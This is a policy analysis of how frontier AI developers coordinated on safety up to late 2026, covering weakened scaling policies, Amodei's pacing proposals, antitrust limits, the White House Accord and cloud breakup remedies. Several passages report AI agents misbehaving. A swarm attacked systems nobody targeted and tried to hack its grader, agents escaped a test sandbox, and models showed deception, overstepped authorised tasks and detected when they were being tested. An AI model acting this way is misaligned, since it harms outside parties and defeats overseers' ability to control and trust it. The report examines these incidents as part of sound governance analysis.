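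The developers could make a real safety argument for the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from two months earlier, warns that a copy may have the original's skill at programming or chemistry without its safeguards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a policy institute that favours government action on the problem, adds that some of the copied models could have military uses. Others described the arrangement mainly as a matter of business or national rivalry. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treated it as a defence against industrial espionage. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported that Chinese state media called it a sign of American anxiety.

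The limits of the exchange fit the companies' commercial interests better than they fit the risk, even if the companies sincerely care about both. If a Chinese developer distilled Claude and added safeguards as good as Anthropic's, most of the danger would be gone, but Anthropic would still lose customers and its terms of service would still forbid the copying. The exchange would do nothing about the more dangerous case of another developer building an equally capable model without distillation and giving it no safeguards.

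If the exchange works, it will also make compute matter more, because developers with few chips will lose one of their best ways to keep up with developers that have many.

### Restraint

Anthropic came closest to promising restraint. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks.

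In 2025, several companies made their safeguards depend on their rivals' actions. OpenAI reserved the right in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

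Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework began to allow the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it consider lowering its safeguards on much the same grounds. Meta's strictest limit applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

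Each clause is reasonable for one company, but together they can lower everyone's standards. Suppose one developer stops blocking questions about dangerous viruses. A second can then argue that removing its own block would add little risk, since people can already get the answers from the first. If the second removes its block, a third has an even better excuse. The Forum has pointed out the opposite problem, that a company with fixed limits could fall behind rivals that have none.

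Other policies became weaker without mention of competitors. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft policy. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. One of its executives said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that OpenAI,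 Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly the only developer with such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In a close race where at least one competitor lacks such measures, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

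The second commitment does apply more easily when fewer companies have such a model, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor that has one. One company that publishes little is enough to prevent the commitment from applying, and xAI alone might have done so.

The clearest restraint in this period came from companies acting alone or from government orders. Anthropic added stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, and in April 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. When Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

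### How much did small numbers help?

The cross-testing is the best evidence that leading developers coordinated on safety. Two companies could arrange it between themselves, without a summit or a law, whereas 40 developers would probably find it much harder to open their models to one another. The Forum's information-sharing agreement probably also benefited from having only six members, because they had to trust each other with details of how to attack their models.

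Governments deserve much of the credit for the promises. The White House brought the first seven companies together, and Britain and South Korea secured the Seoul commitments. The Forum also seems partly a result of government pressure, since one of the White House commitments was to establish or join a body for sharing information, and four of the companies founded the Forum within a week. Public alarm about AI was high in 2023, which probably made the companies keener to be seen signing something. That would help explain why so many made promises that nobody could check.

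Shared interest explains the developers' exchanges of information at least as well as their small number does. All the participants wanted to stop jailbreaks and distillation, and none had to give up an advantage to do so. But a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. The group made no visible progress on coordinating delays, even though its members had a forum, a common vocabulary and years of experience working together.

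The weakening of safety policies is also hard to explain by the number of developers alone. The leading American developers were the same five in mid-2026 as in late 2023, when their promises were getting stronger. The group that needed to coordinate may well have grown, because Chinese developers had come within months of the frontier, and that would support the idea that coordination gets harder as a group grows. But those developers caught up while owning a small fraction of the world's compute, so concentrating the chips had not kept the group small.

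The few developers with the most compute did not all want to cooperate, either. xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but stayed out of the Forum and ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also ignored the survey. In a group of only five developers, one member's refusal to take part may be reason enough for the others not to slow down.

Competition law may have made the companies look less cooperative than they were willing to be. The Forum had to design its exchanges to comply with antitrust rules, and agreeing to delay products would carry more legal risk than sharing lists of jailbreaks. A government could remove that obstacle for American companies. But in mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing down or pausing, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries,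 including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. One government could not meet that condition alone, and neither could the Forum, which had no Chinese members.

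## What did the slowdown talks of late 2026 show?

In September 2026, the leaders of four American developers said publicly that AI progress should slow down. Several of them had already said they might support a slowdown if everyone else did too. This time one leader had a plan, and AI agents from another leader's company had recently attacked outside computer systems. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back models, but the developers had not announced a common limit on their pace.

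### Nine hours on a Saturday

The attack involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was also worried by how much faster AI had been advancing since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

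Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Washington time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman agreed at 12.30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's reply was the most surprising because, although he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, he had stayed out of the industry's more recent appeals. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

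The developers responded so quickly partly because they were already talking to each other. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said a few days later that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In July, senior employees of several developers had signed a statement that described strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked the US government to support a global effort.

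They were also under political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, congressional elections were seven weeks away, and some legislators wanted to stay in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei did not call for a pause. By pacing he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm this. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. His plan has three steps:

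1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators in the first step would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine both the training process and the finished model. The other two steps depend heavily on this one, because a developer is more likely to slow down if it can trust that its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

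For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

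The second step probably could not gain as much time as Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. He later estimated that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Using up that entire lead would gain them a year at most. Gaining more time would require China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back.

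### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law lets a company slow its own work, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several AI developers agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers might pay the same price for something worse. A court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if they signed nothing, but it needs more evidence than similar behaviour alone.

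Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would have a better chance if they could present their agreement as a safety standard, since competitors in many industries lawfully set standards together.

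On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

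The posts of 12 September are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because endorsing the direction of an essay does not commit anyone to a schedule. The plaintiffs might be more interested in the private talks Lehane described, but they would also have to show that they lost something, which may be difficult because the companies released better models that autumn. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December.

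Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from talking, because a plaintiff who wins can recover three times the damage. Suppose a court found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year. The damage would be $480 million, and the companies would owe $1.44 billion.

### Do the developers need an exemption?

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or new laws. Lehane pointed to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

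Both may be right, because their examples involve different kinds of cooperation. Airlines can tell each other about a faulty part without limiting flights. AI developers can likewise share information about attacks on their models, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do. Agreeing not to train larger models before a set date would be much riskier.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed exempting only the safer kind of cooperation, the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reports that this exemption was included in a defence bill. It would do little for an agreement on the pace of AI development. The US Justice Department could promise not to prosecute the developers, but private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue, so full protection would probably require a broader law. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no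 world" in which he would grant such an exemption to companies this powerful, because they could use it to collude (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Under existing law, each company can already delay its own models and publish its safety methods, and all of them can ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone. An exemption would also let them settle that limit among themselves. People who worry about concentrated power have good reason to oppose this, since the companies could use that freedom to hold back cheap models as well as dangerous ones.

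Asking the government for a limit only helps if it is willing to impose one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". If developers can't make a private agreement and the president won't impose a limit, each developer can only slow down on its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he wanted the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should establish:

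1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions laws might eventually make sense but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the government for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

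None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. That may be why Huang, who had not joined the calls to slow down, was willing to sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

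Still, unlike earlier arrangements, the accord included both Musk's AI company, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, and all its main American rivals. The government did not have to negotiate with hundreds of companies to get their signatures. However, Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers to other developers, did not sign, although they own much of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

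### What the developers did next

The table compares words with actions for five developers.

| Developer | September | Late September to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing, promised embedded evaluators and signed the accord | Began working with evaluators, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and announced delays on 30 November |
| OpenAI | Endorsed pacing, promised embedded evaluators and signed the accord | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November |
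| Meta | Signed the accord | Introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October |
| Moonshot AI | Did not sign | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company giving up a planned release. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model, due in October, had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Fortune had reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

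OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model, so shelving it was a sacrifice. But it acted on its own tests, and nothing suggests that it needed its rivals' agreement. It also kept launching other products, and on the day of the accord it presented a new personal assistant and other more independent AI tools. While Altman was speaking, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

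GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI reported that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the previous model on the market, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. The delay may therefore have given users a safer model than GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, a familiar problem for OpenAI that makes good results harder to trust.

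Fifty-eight days after Amodei's essay calling for slower progress, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis scored the model 65 at its highest setting, up from 53 for Fable 5.1 in October. Anthropic may have finished training it before the essay appeared, so the release doesn't necessarily contradict the essay. If Anthropic held Fable 5.2 for about 114 days before release, as it apparently did with the original Fable, it had the model by mid-July. So the release is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to sell powerful models than of how fast it was training new ones.

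### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei proposed more direct measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but set out five principles for a law covering developers at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks when they began training a model or using it internally, submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as public releases. Developers would also have to meet safety requirements before crossing certain capability thresholds, and wait before using a much better model to help build the next one.

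Anthropic adopted its own version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to research how to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is allowed. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security, Parekh reports.

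A waiting period matters more as self-improvement gets faster. If a developer needs *b* days to build a new model and must wait *w* days before using it to build the next, the number of generations it can complete in a year is:

365 / (*b* + *w*)

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
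| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If each model takes four months, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI reduces that time to ten days, the same wait more than halves the number of generations, and a 90-day wait cuts it by about 90%. The formula assumes that the developer makes no progress while it waits. In practice, the developer could keep working with its previous model, so the real effect would be smaller.

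Such a rule could also restrain a dominant developer without giving anyone else more compute. Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead of its rival and can build a model in ten days. It could be nine generations ahead with no waiting period, but only about one ahead if both had to wait 90 days. The rule would only work if inspectors could tell what the developer was using its best model for, and if the developer could not avoid the wait by claiming that each improvement was too small to count.

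Anthropic's measures are experiments that it can end at any time. They still mark a change from February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone, because competitors might not pause too. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American developer.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta was not among the four developers that endorsed pacing on 12 September. When it signed the accord, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence in AI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Thirteen days later, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and claimed its new models led the field on agent tasks. By 9 November it had added a cheaper model, Muse Ember. None of this broke the accord, which allows companies to develop models as fast as they like.

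Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points, 21 fewer than Fable 5.2. A developer that far behind has a commercial reason to keep going while others slow down. It may also do less harm by continuing, since its models are not the most advanced. But if the leaders slowed down, it would have time to catch up, and the leaders would then have to decide whether to keep waiting.

In China, Moonshot and Alibaba both launched major models within ten weeks of the essay, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind there. Moonshot did make one concession to safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot still released the weights of a model much better at hacking. The change made the best open-weight model somewhat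 less dangerous but did not noticeably slow Moonshot's progress.

### Is pacing good for Anthropic?

Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown, and it wanted the government to require the kind of testing and auditing it already did. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman gave safety as the reason, but Anthropic went ahead on 19 November with the largest initial public offering on record.

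Sacks was more suspicious. On the night the essay came out, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, he would conclude that they were trying to write regulations in their own favour or influence the election.

By Sacks's test, Anthropic's November measures count in its favour, although it adopted them eleven weeks after the essay, and after the elections. The measures also seem to have done it little harm with investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

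Because the proposed law would apply only near the frontier, a small start-up would not have to pay for inspections it could not afford. But a challenger would face the rules just as it was catching up. Equal waiting periods would also tend to preserve the current ranking, since a company three months behind would have to wait as long as the leader. That would suit Anthropic while it led, and also its rivals if they feared Anthropic was about to extend its lead.

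Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more practical. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the government can fine the bank, whereas Anthropic can ask an evaluator it has invited to leave. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower salaries may hope to work for the company they are checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of its client Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

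Amodei's proposed law would address the first part of this objection by requiring evaluators and letting official testers block a model. It might not solve the problem of pay. Until Congress passes it, evaluators can make Anthropic's promises more believable by reporting what they see, but they can't force the company to keep those promises.

### Two governments, no agreed limit

Having few parties did not ensure agreement between the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI compute and nearly all its leading developers. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. By early October, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei praised the reporting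 channel in his November essay.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

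An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power station in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. But the channel would help mainly after something had gone wrong, and neither government had accepted a limit on training or self-improvement.

The parties' willingness to agree matters more here than their number. If two governments each had an independent 30% chance of accepting a real limit, both would accept only 9% of the time, whereas four companies with a 90% chance each would all accept about 66% of the time. The American government was also trying to stay ahead of China, partly by withholding chips, so the Chinese government had reason to suspect that any proposed limit was meant to keep China behind.

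Another difficulty is that a speed limit on AI would be harder to verify than the missile treaties Amodei compares it with. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's silos from satellites. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better model. To verify the limit, each country would have to let the other learn a good deal about its most valuable technology.

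### Did it help to have so few developers?

The Hugging Face attack, faster progress and the coming election explain the timing of the talks better than the small number of developers does, since the same five American developers had led the industry for years without proposing a joint slowdown. But four leaders could endorse the same idea in a day much more easily than 40 could have, and the White House could seat everyone it needed for the accord at one table.

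The small number of companies also created a legal problem. If 40 minor developers agreed to work more slowly, their customers would hardly be affected because they could buy from someone else, but an agreement among the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok could affect most of the market. That is why the subscribers' complaint was plausible and why Hawley refused to consider an exemption. Concentration may make it easier for companies to reach an agreement, but it also gives courts and legislators more reason to distrust the agreement.

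The relevant group was also larger than it looked. Amodei wrote in November of a "sizable number" of actors able to build powerful AI, and he said the acceptable length of a slowdown depended on China. American companies owned most of the world's compute, but they could not slow down for long without worrying about Moonshot and Alibaba, which had far less compute.

The autumn's events can't show how a larger group would have behaved. With 40 frontier developers, OpenAI might have felt more pressure to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and perhaps nobody would have answered Amodei's essay. The events also don't show what the same few companies would have done under a president who wanted a binding limit. Trump opposed one, and the lawsuit gave the companies another reason to be careful. Twelve weeks is also a short time to judge a plan that depends on new laws, and outsiders may have missed some restraint,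 because they rarely learn about a training run that a company decides not to start.

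## Would breaking up the largest compute owners make AI safer?

Antitrust law made the autumn's slowdown talks legally risky, but it also gives governments ways to weaken the companies involved. Most breakup proposals target the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent compute to AI developers while their parent companies also build AI. Separating these businesses from their parent companies could make AI easier to oversee and would not add a frontier developer at first. Splitting an AI developer in two is riskier because it creates another competitor.

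### From blocked mergers to break-ups

Merger control lets a regulator block a deal or attach conditions to it. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs are in most mobile phones, it promised to keep Arm a neutral supplier. The European Commission found the promise inadequate, American and British regulators also objected, and Nvidia dropped the deal. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, points out that one regulator can often block a merger alone, because a company that sells worldwide can rarely exclude a single country from the deal.

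Blocking mergers would probably not have prevented today's concentration. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and listed about 80 large mergers and acquisitions. It concluded that companies came to dominate their stage of the chain mainly by growing, not by buying competitors. Cloud companies and AI developers tied themselves together through contracts and minority stakes, which regulators find harder to challenge than a takeover.

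Other remedies change how a company behaves or what it owns. A neutrality rule requires a cloud company to serve all customers equally and on reasonable terms. Interoperability rules require its systems to work with other providers', so customers can leave more easily. Structural separation would let Google keep its cloud or its Gemini models, but not both. Regulators could also divide one company into competitors. Belfield gives the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with data centres of similar number and quality.

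| Remedy | Independent owners of compute | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger or partnership | No change | Possibly fewer, if a developer can't get compute any other way |
| Equal terms for all customers | No change | Possibly more over time |
| Interoperability | No change | Little change |
| Separating clouds from models | A new company with the old one's chips | No change at first |
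| Splitting a cloud company | One more | No change at first |
| Splitting a developer | One more, if it owns its chips | One more |

### The case for using them

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A handful of companies dominate chips and cloud computing, which everyone else in the industry needs. These companies can overcharge customers, copy customers' products or favour their own models. Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, also expect concentration to increase inequality and give a few companies too much influence over politics. They consider open-source models only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

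Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits, which usually come after the harm. The United States has long had such rules for railways, telephones and electricity. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* lists among its tools separation between layers, equal access, interoperability and a publicly owned cloud, which would keep the government from depending on a few suppliers.

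Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, applies these ideas to cloud computing in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Amazon earns 29% of the industry's revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. He would have Congress order all three to sell or spin off their clouds, and then forbid any cloud company from owning the models and applications that run on its machines. He would also ban large discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, require free data transfers, and make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

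Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a breakup, because some investors value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. Amazon could be hard to persuade, since its cloud business earns 66% of its profits. Ramzanali drafted sample legislative text in a longer report, according to James Baratta of *The American Prospect*.

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also calls for divestment, but puts more emphasis on supervision. A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test cloud providers, as regulators do with banks. Governments would buy less from the three largest providers and pay for some public compute, without trying to replace private companies.

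These proposals are not mainly meant to make advanced AI safer. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the present market may be holding back innovation. If they are right, breaking it up would speed up AI development, which people who favour pacing would see as a drawback.

### What happened to AT&T

The best-known American break-up was AT&T's. Until 1984 the company owned most of the country's telephone system. It ran local networks and the main long-distance service, made the equipment in its Western Electric factories, and did research at Bell Labs. Long-distance competitors needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers, much as Anthropic needs Google's and Amazon's data centres. The long-distance companies complained that AT&T gave them worse connections than it gave itself.

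The US Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974. The trial began in 1981, the two sides settled in January 1982, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984, more than nine years after the lawsuit. AT&T kept long distance, manufacturing and most of Bell Labs, but gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not offer most long-distance service themselves. Competition came from separating local service from long distance, since the regional companies served different territories and dividing them created hardly any direct competition.

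AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half by 1996. Prices fell too, partly because regulators reduced the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American inventors patented more in telecommunications after the break-up, mainly at companies outside the old AT&T system.

The separation did not last. A federal judge supervised it until Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let the regional companies sell long-distance service if they opened their local networks to competitors. The regional companies then began buying each other. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, and by the end of 2006 only three of the seven were left.

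Basic research also suffered. The local companies had helped pay for Bell Labs out of their regulated revenue, which let its scientists work on problems with no immediate commercial use. In 1996, AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs with its equipment business, and in 2008 the successor company pulled out of basic physics research. AI safety research could be similarly vulnerable if it depends on the profits of a large parent company.

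If the government sued in December 2026, an AI antitrust case that took as long as AT&T's would end in early 2036. The world's stock of AI compute has been doubling about every seven months. Even if that growth slowed considerably, the chips in dispute at the start of the case would be a tiny part of the total by the end.

### Where enforcement stands

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on three partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and some rights of consultation and control, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. They warned that such deals could make switching harder and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers,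 but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

American courts and agencies have since been reluctant to break up companies. In a case about internet search, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025. That September, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In November, the FTC lost its case to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. As of early December 2026, no American agency appears to have sued to separate a cloud business from an AI business.

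The European Union has gone furthest in regulating cloud services. Its Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers. After investigations that began in November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services to the list of gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud.

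Designation as gatekeepers would limit Amazon's and Microsoft's freedom to favour their own products and require them to let customers move data elsewhere, according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. Amazon warned that this would reduce investment in Europe. Microsoft complained that the investigation had left out Google's cloud and Gemini, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). Microsoft has a point if the aim is to restrain concentrated AI power, because Google owns more AI compute than either Microsoft or Amazon.

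Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that a draft decision planned for the designation to happen that month. By early December, two unnamed sources had told Reuters that the designation was coming, but the Commission had not confirmed it, according to Pritchard (2026) in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*. The companies would have six months to comply. If the Commission acted in December, the process would take about 19 months from investigation to compliance, far less time than the AT&T case took. But designation would not break up either company, because the law allows structural remedies only after repeated violations.

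Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same AI partnerships as the FTC and blocked none of them. In July 2025, one of its inquiry groups recommended that it consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. In October 2026, it was considering such rules for Microsoft's business software (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*). The authority was concerned that Microsoft made it too hard for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

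### What the milder remedies would do for safety

A ban on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers might have reduced racing, because OpenAI and Anthropic might never have reached the frontier without money and chips from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The ban would also have left Google DeepMind, whose parent company has its own chips, with fewer serious competitors to restrain it.

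Equal terms would help universities and small developers more than the leaders, who now get the largest discounts. Over several years, this could bring more companies close to the frontier. Equal terms could also prevent a cloud company from charging a careful developer less than a reckless one, or from refusing a customer it considered dangerous. Ramzanali's neutrality rule would require providers to publish their policies on denying service, so it would still allow some refusals. A legislator who cared about safety would need to specify when a provider must refuse.

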